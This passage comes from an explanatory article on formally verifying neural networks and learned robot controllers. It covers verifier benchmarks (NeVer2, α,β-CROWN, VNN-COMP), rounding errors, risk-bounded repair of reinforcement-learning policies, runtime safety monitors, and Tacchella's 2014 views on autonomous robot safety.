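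Demarchi and colleagues compared NeVer2 with NNV, which also uses star sets, and with α,β-CROWN, which had won the annual verification competition three years in a row. α,β-CROWN passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Each tool had 15 minutes per problem. For the over-approximate and mixed modes, they counted only "safe" verdicts.

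| Problems | Number | α,β-CROWN | NNV | NeVer2, complete | NeVer2, mixed | NeVer2, over-approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 172 | 170 | 61 | 100 | 78 | 61 |
| Cruise control | 15 | – | – | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Lunar Lander | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 18 | 18 |
| Dubins Rejoin (formation flying) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
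| Drone hovering | 16 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **499** | **482** | **271** | **332** | **196** | **179** |

α,β-CROWN was clearly the strongest. It solved every problem in the table except two from ACAS Xu, where a memory leak stopped it, and the 15 on cruise control. Dubins Rejoin shows the cost of splitting most clearly. Its network has 768 units and starts with a layer of 256, and complete NeVer2 solved 6 of the 96 problems.

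The totals for the two faster modes look worse than they should, because the networks in the cruise-control and drone problems violated every property, and these modes cannot confirm a violation. The mixed mode's extra split per layer helped only on ACAS Xu, where it added 17 proofs.

Only NeVer2 could handle the cruise-control problems, in which a network controls a car's speed behind another vehicle. The other tools accept a separate interval for each input, but these problems need conditions that link several inputs. For example, "the gap is shorter than the distance the car covers in two seconds" depends on both gap and speed, so separate intervals cannot express it. Demarchi and colleagues acknowledge that NNV's algorithm should be able to cope and that the obstacle was the component that reads the property. NeVer2's advantage here was in the conditions users could specify, which matters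 when a realistic safety condition links several inputs. NeVer2 found the network unsafe in all 15 cases.

At least 312 of the 499 problems concerned local robustness. A proof of local robustness covers only inputs near a single input, so it doesn't establish how the controller behaves over a whole flight or drive.

### A common format and a yearly competition

In their 2018 survey, Leofante and colleagues called for common standards and a shared library of test problems, because most researchers were using their own case studies. Both now exist. Networks are stored in a file format called ONNX and properties in VNN-LIB, which the Genoa group has helped to standardise. A VNN-LIB file describes the violation to search for.

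The format also limits the properties people can specify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces accounts of two workarounds. The designers of an aircraft-taxiing problem needed a condition that linked inputs to outputs, so they added a connection that copied the inputs into the output layer. The designers of a power-grid problem needed sines and cosines, so they built them into the network. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the standard on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025.

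pyNeVer entered the competition in 2024 but was not among the seven tools ranked in 2025. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. NNV and nnenum, which both use star sets, came fifth and sixth. NeuralSAT has the same basic design as an SMT solver, but the component that checks the arithmetic is made for neural networks. The general idea that Pulina and Tacchella brought to the field in 2010 is therefore still competitive, although the general-purpose solvers they used are not. The VNN-COMP website gives 24 and 25 July 2026, in Lisbon, as the dates of the seventh competition.

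Under the rules, a correct verdict earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect verdict loses 150. Yet two of the seven tools now include methods that do not give full proofs. NNV has added a statistical method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, which came last, samples inputs and can report "safe" without a proof.

### Rounding

Most of the mathematics above assumes real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. The order of the additions can also affect the result. A proof over the real numbers can therefore fail for the program if the gap between the output and a limit is smaller than the accumulated rounding error.

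Verifiers also round numbers as they compute. In the pruning study, Marabou sometimes stopped immediately and reported that no adversarial example existed, so a user who trusted the report would have believed that the network was robust. MIPVerify sometimes returned something that was not a number. Guidotti and colleagues suspected numerical instability in both tools and counted these cases as timeouts. MIPVerify's developers confirmed the problem in their tool.

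One remedy is to leave a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error. Another is to design the verifier so that its bounds account for rounding, as the developers of PyRAT do. The most direct remedy is to verify the code that runs the network, using tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports tests of several such tools on a collection of neural-network programs. Networks of 64 to 512 units, roughly the size of the ACAS Xu networks, were at the upper limit of what the tools could handle, and some of the tools' definite verdicts were wrong.

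### The present reach

Progress since 2010 has been enormous by parameter count. The robot-arm network had 25 parameters, while the largest network in the 2025 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million. Its test problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values of an image. The single-pixel problems, however, are much narrower than the 2010 property, which covered every position of the arm.

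Parameter counts can also be misleading, because the difficulty of verifying a network depends heavily on its number of inputs. One set of problems in the competition has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small pieces. Dividing each input into a hundred steps gives ten thousand pieces for these networks, but 100 to the power of 150,528 for VGG-16, which has 150,528 inputs.

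Language models are much larger still. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because each layer multiplies computed values together and passes them through exponentials. The competition includes a set of image-recognising transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team proposed them after reducing the number of layers and attention heads and replacing one standard component to make verification feasible. These networks label about 60 per cent of images correctly, and the verifiers have to show that a label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255.

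## Learned controllers and the safety of autonomous robots

A robot acts thousands of times in a row, and each action changes what its sensors detect next, so proving limits on a network's output is not enough to prove that the robot is safe. Tacchella also worked on this problem, and he discussed autonomous robots for much of his March 2014 interview with Muehlhauser.

### The 2014 forecast

Before the interview, Tacchella wrote to Muehlhauser that he was "quite skeptical" that strongly autonomous robots would appear unless someone showed convincingly that they were harmless to their surroundings. Aircraft makers follow design processes meant to keep errors out ("correct by construction") and trust parts that have a long record of working ("proven in use"). Tacchella didn't think these approaches would be enough for robots, so he expected formal analysis to matter more for them than for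 any other device.

Muehlhauser asked whether companies and governments would really wait for safety to catch up, given the economic and military incentives to build more capable machines. Tacchella replied that engineers know this pressure well. He mentioned a published catalogue of more than 100 software "horror stories" and said he couldn't rule out something bad happening when autonomous robots reached the market.

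He therefore expected traditional risk analysis to prevail for robots that have little autonomy or are unlikely to do serious harm, since their makers may accept some accidents because preventing them all would cost too much. For robots with strong autonomy and the potential for serious harm, he believed there would be a "strong deterrent" against stretching traditional methods to cover them. He did not address the military incentive, which is a gap in the argument because buyers of weapons want them to be able to do harm.

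His example was a shipping company that buys a fleet of Google's autonomous cars and sends them out to deliver parcels with nobody inside. He thought this was technically feasible in 2014 but would not happen "any time soon", for four reasons:

- Ethical: people may not want a machine that can decide to run down a pedestrian. An autopilot can also kill people, but only by failing.
- Technical: a car has to avoid hazardous behaviour with no operator ready to press an emergency stop, whereas a pilot can always take over from the autopilot.
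- Economic: even if the technology to ensure safety existed, it might cost too much.
- Legal: after an accident, the blame might lie with the car maker, the company that put the system together, the supplier of the AI or the operator.

### How driverless vehicles got permission

Driverless vehicles reached the public about six years later. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the general public. That December, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Nuro to run driverless delivery vehicles commercially, a use very close to Tacchella's example.

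California's rules at the time required the manufacturer to certify that it had tested its vehicles and had concluded from the results that they were safe for public roads. The rules did not require a formal proof. The companies relied mainly on simulation, staged tests on closed tracks and driving on public roads.

Self-driving cars had not yet driven far enough to show that they killed fewer people than human drivers did. Americans had about one road death for every 90 million miles driven in 2019, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, mostly with a safety driver. Regulators accepted indirect evidence, combined with limits on where the cars could operate.

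Tacchella was wrong if he meant that such vehicles would have to wait for formal analysis. Testing and a record of use, which he thought would not be enough, got them onto the road. He was partly right that the companies would need to convince someone first. They had to apply for permission, but regulators can be convinced by much less than a proof. The companies started in small areas, with staff who could help remotely when a car had trouble. California suspended the permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

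### Before use and during use

Muehlhauser also quoted a 1999 argument by Levitt that robots on roads and in homes will meet events nobody has modelled. Control theory would then not be enough, because it works out responses in advance from a model of what can happen, and robots would have to weigh decisions as they go. Levitt added that stopping the robot at every surprise would be impractical and sometimes unsafe.

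Tacchella agreed about control theory but doubted that a robot could do so much reasoning while it works. Even reasoning about plain true-or-false facts can take exponential time, and real situations are more complicated. A planner that is usually quick but occasionally slow could also be dangerous, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second and 28 metres in two seconds.

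He did not think verification before use would be enough either. The number of possible situations grows too fast, some of the logics needed to describe time, space and probability are undecidable, and most situations a robot will meet are hard to specify in advance.

He therefore expected engineers to combine methods. They would design the robot to be correct by construction, then verify and test it before use. While the robot runs, small programs called runtime monitors would check that certain safety conditions hold, without any "deep" reasoning. Design tools could generate these monitors automatically. He also wanted robots to have bodies made of soft or yielding materials, because a robot that cannot hit hard needs fewer guarantees about its software.

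### Risk in a learned policy

Tacchella's work on controllers mostly concerned the second of these steps, verification before use. The controllers came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring the most reward. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Designers can discourage harm by including a penalty for it in the rewards, but Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014), in *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, argued that learning with several objectives does not by itself ensure safe behaviour overall. Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2017), in *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning*, set out to bound the risk that an agent damages its surroundings or itself after learning.

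Their method combines the policy with a model of the environment. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability that this action leads to state s′. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then

$$P(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,p(s' \mid s,a)$$

This gives a Markov chain, a list of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The risk r(s) is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe and 0 if no unsafe state is reachable from s. For all other states,

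$$r(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,r(s')$$

Programs called probabilistic model checkers solve these equations. The policy passes if the risk from the starting state is at most a chosen limit λ.

*A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, a 2015 paper by Pathak, Ábrahám, Tacchella and colleagues, gives a small example in which a robot tries to catch an object that moves at random between two places. Catching the object is safe at place 1 but dangerous at place 2. If the robot also moves at random, and starts at place 2 with the object at place 1, the risk of a dangerous catch is 1/2. The risk falls to 4/9 if the robot, whenever it is at place 1, stays there with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5.

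Their repair method makes many small changes of this kind. It finds the most probable path to an unsafe state, picks a state on that path, and shifts some probability from its riskier successors to safer ones. It then recalculates the risks and repeats. It gives priority to states near the end of the path, because repairing them later would change the risks of the states before them and could undo earlier repairs. Pathak and colleagues proved that no step increases the risk from any state.

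They tested the method on simulated robots that had to cross a square grid without entering "fatal" states. They aimed for a risk of at most 0.001 and limited each run to 2,700 seconds.

| Grid side | States | Risk before | Risk after | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2,305 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 128 | 16,385 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 24 |
| 256 | 65,537 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 193 |
| 512 | 262,145 | 0.168 | 0.101 | timeout |
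| 512, rechecking every 20 repairs | 262,145 | 0.168 | 0 | 167 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,577 | 0.105 | 0.104 | timeout |
| 1,024, rechecking every 100 repairs | 1,048,577 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 407 |

The repairs took a few thousandths of a second at most, while recalculating risks and choosing states took nearly all the time. Rechecking less often helped a great deal, although the last run still ended at 36 times the target risk. A million states is also not many for a robot that works among people, because adding one pedestrian's position to the largest grid would raise the number to about a trillion.

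The zeros in the table must come from rounding. The method only changes the probabilities of moves and never removes a possible move, so a robot that could reach a fatal state before the repair still can afterwards. NeVer, by contrast, guaranteed that no allowed input would break the limits. The table also doesn't show how often the repaired robots still reached their goal, and a policy can reduce its risk by getting less done.

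Pathak and colleagues also claim that when no repair step remains, the policy has the lowest possible risk. This holds if the probabilities in each state can be adjusted separately, as on the grid, but it fails if states share parameters. Suppose the catching robot must stay put with the same probability in both places, starting at 0.5. Lowering this probability to 0.1 would cut the risk from 0.5 to about 0.36. But judged by the current risks, the change looks good at place 2 and bad at place 1, so it does not count as a repair step and the method stops at 0.5. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so a policy stored in one has this problem throughout.

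### From the simulator to the home

For real robots, someone also has to supply the probabilities in the Markov chain. In a simulated game of air hockey, described by Pathak, Metta and colleagues, in *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*, a robot arm learned to defend its goal. Every 20 milliseconds the program chose a change in the arm's angle, favouring actions with a high learned value Q:

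$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\kappa Q(s,b)}}$$

A larger κ makes the policy choose its best action more often. Pathak and colleagues estimated the next-state probabilities from simulator runs, so the calculated risk is only as accurate as those estimates. If an action leads to harm once in a thousand times and is simulated 500 times, there is a 61 per cent chance that the harm never occurs and is missing from the model.

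When the policy was too risky, a tool called COMICS listed paths to unsafe states, and the program adjusted the Q-values along them. Such a list explains the policy only in the sense that Tacchella, in his interview with Muehlhauser, called a "behavioral explanation." He said that verifying a network shows whether it meets its specification and, if not, where it fails, but does not reveal which "reasoning rule" each neuron implements.

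The group applied the same approach to iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, in *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013). The robot had to reach for objects without hitting nearby obstacles. It learned in a simulator to avoid damage, and the program then analysed and corrected the learned policy automatically.

A harder case is a robot whose owner can change its behaviour. *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics*, a position paper from about 2015 by Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, describes a hypothetical robot that helps a person with a shared task. At the factory, experts train it in simulation, check its policy and adjust the rewards until it passes. At home, the robot observes its new user, learns again in simulation and is checked again. If it fails, the program tries to repair the policy and checks the result. If that fails too, the robot is reset. They write that methods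 at the time could not handle such cases entirely satisfactorily, partly because the repair method took only limited account of rewards. In *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015), the same three researchers tried out a factory-to-home scenario, measuring risk as the probability of hitting a person.

### Finding the decision that caused the harm

A path to an accident may contain many harmless decisions. A driver might stop at 17 red lights and then speed up too much to brake for a bend, and only the last decision needs correcting. This example is adapted from *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, a 2026 paper by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues from KU Leuven, Saarland University and two other institutions. They call a state safe if some policy could avoid harm from there with certainty. A fault is a decision in a safe state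 that could lead to an unsafe one.

Their program generates runs of the policy that end in failure, finds the faults in them and corrects the policy. When it finds no more faults, it can try to prove that the policy is safe. The policies are collections of decision trees. Each tree sends a state to one of its end points, or leaves, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds up each action's scores across the trees and takes the action with the highest total. If "accelerate" scores 3 and 2 in two trees and "brake" scores 2 and 2, the totals are 5 and 4, so the car accelerates. Changing the scores by slightly more than 1 in total is enough to make it brake.

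The program looks for the smallest changes that alter the decision in every faulty state found so far. It only has to change one leaf per tree for each fault, whereas in a neural network any weight might affect the decision. Other states share those leaves, so one correction can also fix similar faults.

In tests on 13 kinds of planning problem, the policies were unsafe from far fewer starting states than before and, with very few exceptions, reached their goals at least as often. Cascioli and colleagues also proved that the loop ends with a safe policy if there are finitely many states, a safe policy exists, and time and memory are unlimited. In practice, the final verification often ran out of time, though it succeeded in some cases.

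The Saarland researchers describe this as the first such loop for learned policies whose failures unfold over several steps. The Genoa group had been verifying and repairing policies against multi-step failures since 2013, so the claim holds only if policies defined by values for individual states are excluded. The Saarland method improves on the Genoa one by identifying the decision at fault and testing whether the policy still does its job.

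But its definition of safety does not allow for probability. Nobody can guarantee safe driving on an icy road, so no policy is safe there under this definition. A limit such as "at most one accident in a thousand trips" is more useful. Cascioli and colleagues leave the search for faults under such a limit to future work. The Genoa method was designed for limits of this kind.

### Monitors and what happens after an alarm

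In 2016, Tacchella and colleagues combined reinforcement learning, analysis before use and runtime monitoring to help a humanoid robot stand up more safely. Other researchers have since developed "shields", which replace unsafe actions with safe ones while the system is running. They compute a shield in advance from a formal safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment, much as Tacchella suggested for monitors. The shield's safety guarantee depends on that model being accurate.

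A monitored robot also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. For a robot arm, this can be as simple as stopping. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets the arm's motion command to zero and locks its joints with brakes. Stopping leaves the task unfinished, so the researchers use the recorded movements to update the policy. Because the monitor depends on the policy, it has to be revisited when the policy changes.

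A walking robot may fall over if it simply stops, which supports Levitt's warning. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses this problem on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints that picks up an object, carries it across a room and puts it down. A separate fallback policy tries to bring the robot upright with its arms in a default position, but it ignores the surroundings and might swing an arm into the conveyor. The monitor therefore learns to predict whether the robot can still stop safely from its current state. Tacchella wanted monitors to avoid deep reasoning, but a learned monitor is another component whose correctness somebody has to establish.

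### Current systems or imagined future ones

Muehlhauser described all this as a "bottom-up" approach, which extends the methods that work on current systems. He asked what Tacchella thought of working "top-down", by imagining the AI of several decades ahead and using that to guide research now. One of his three examples was Lampson's description of the confinement problem, or how to stop a program from leaking information, which led to a field of research on hidden channels. The other two concerned the boundary between an agent and its environment, and agents that rewrite their own decision-making code. Muehlhauser could only hope that these two would prove as fruitful.

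Tacchella did not know the examples and admitted to an engineer's bias towards the bottom-up approach, which he preferred to call "reductionist" and "pragmatic". He said that if autonomous cars were to become products within a few years, research should make them trustworthy with existing technology.

He nevertheless often cited one speculative paper, Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), which he had found through Diana Gordon's work. Weld and Etzioni asked how to stop software agents from causing harm while carrying out instructions. They proposed letting users mark some conditions as "don't disturb", which an agent must never violate, and others as "restore", which it must put right afterwards. Tacchella said he would not write that kind of paper himself, but that it had made AI researchers more concerned about releasing autonomous agents into the physical world and had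 given him useful guidelines and vocabulary. The paper also supports Muehlhauser's case, because a "don't disturb" condition is a safety property of the kind Tacchella later tried to verify.

Tacchella does not seem to have given another interview or written a general essay on AI safety since. His later views appear in technical work such as the position paper on household robots, which takes the same pragmatic approach by considering one robot and one person in a shared workspace.
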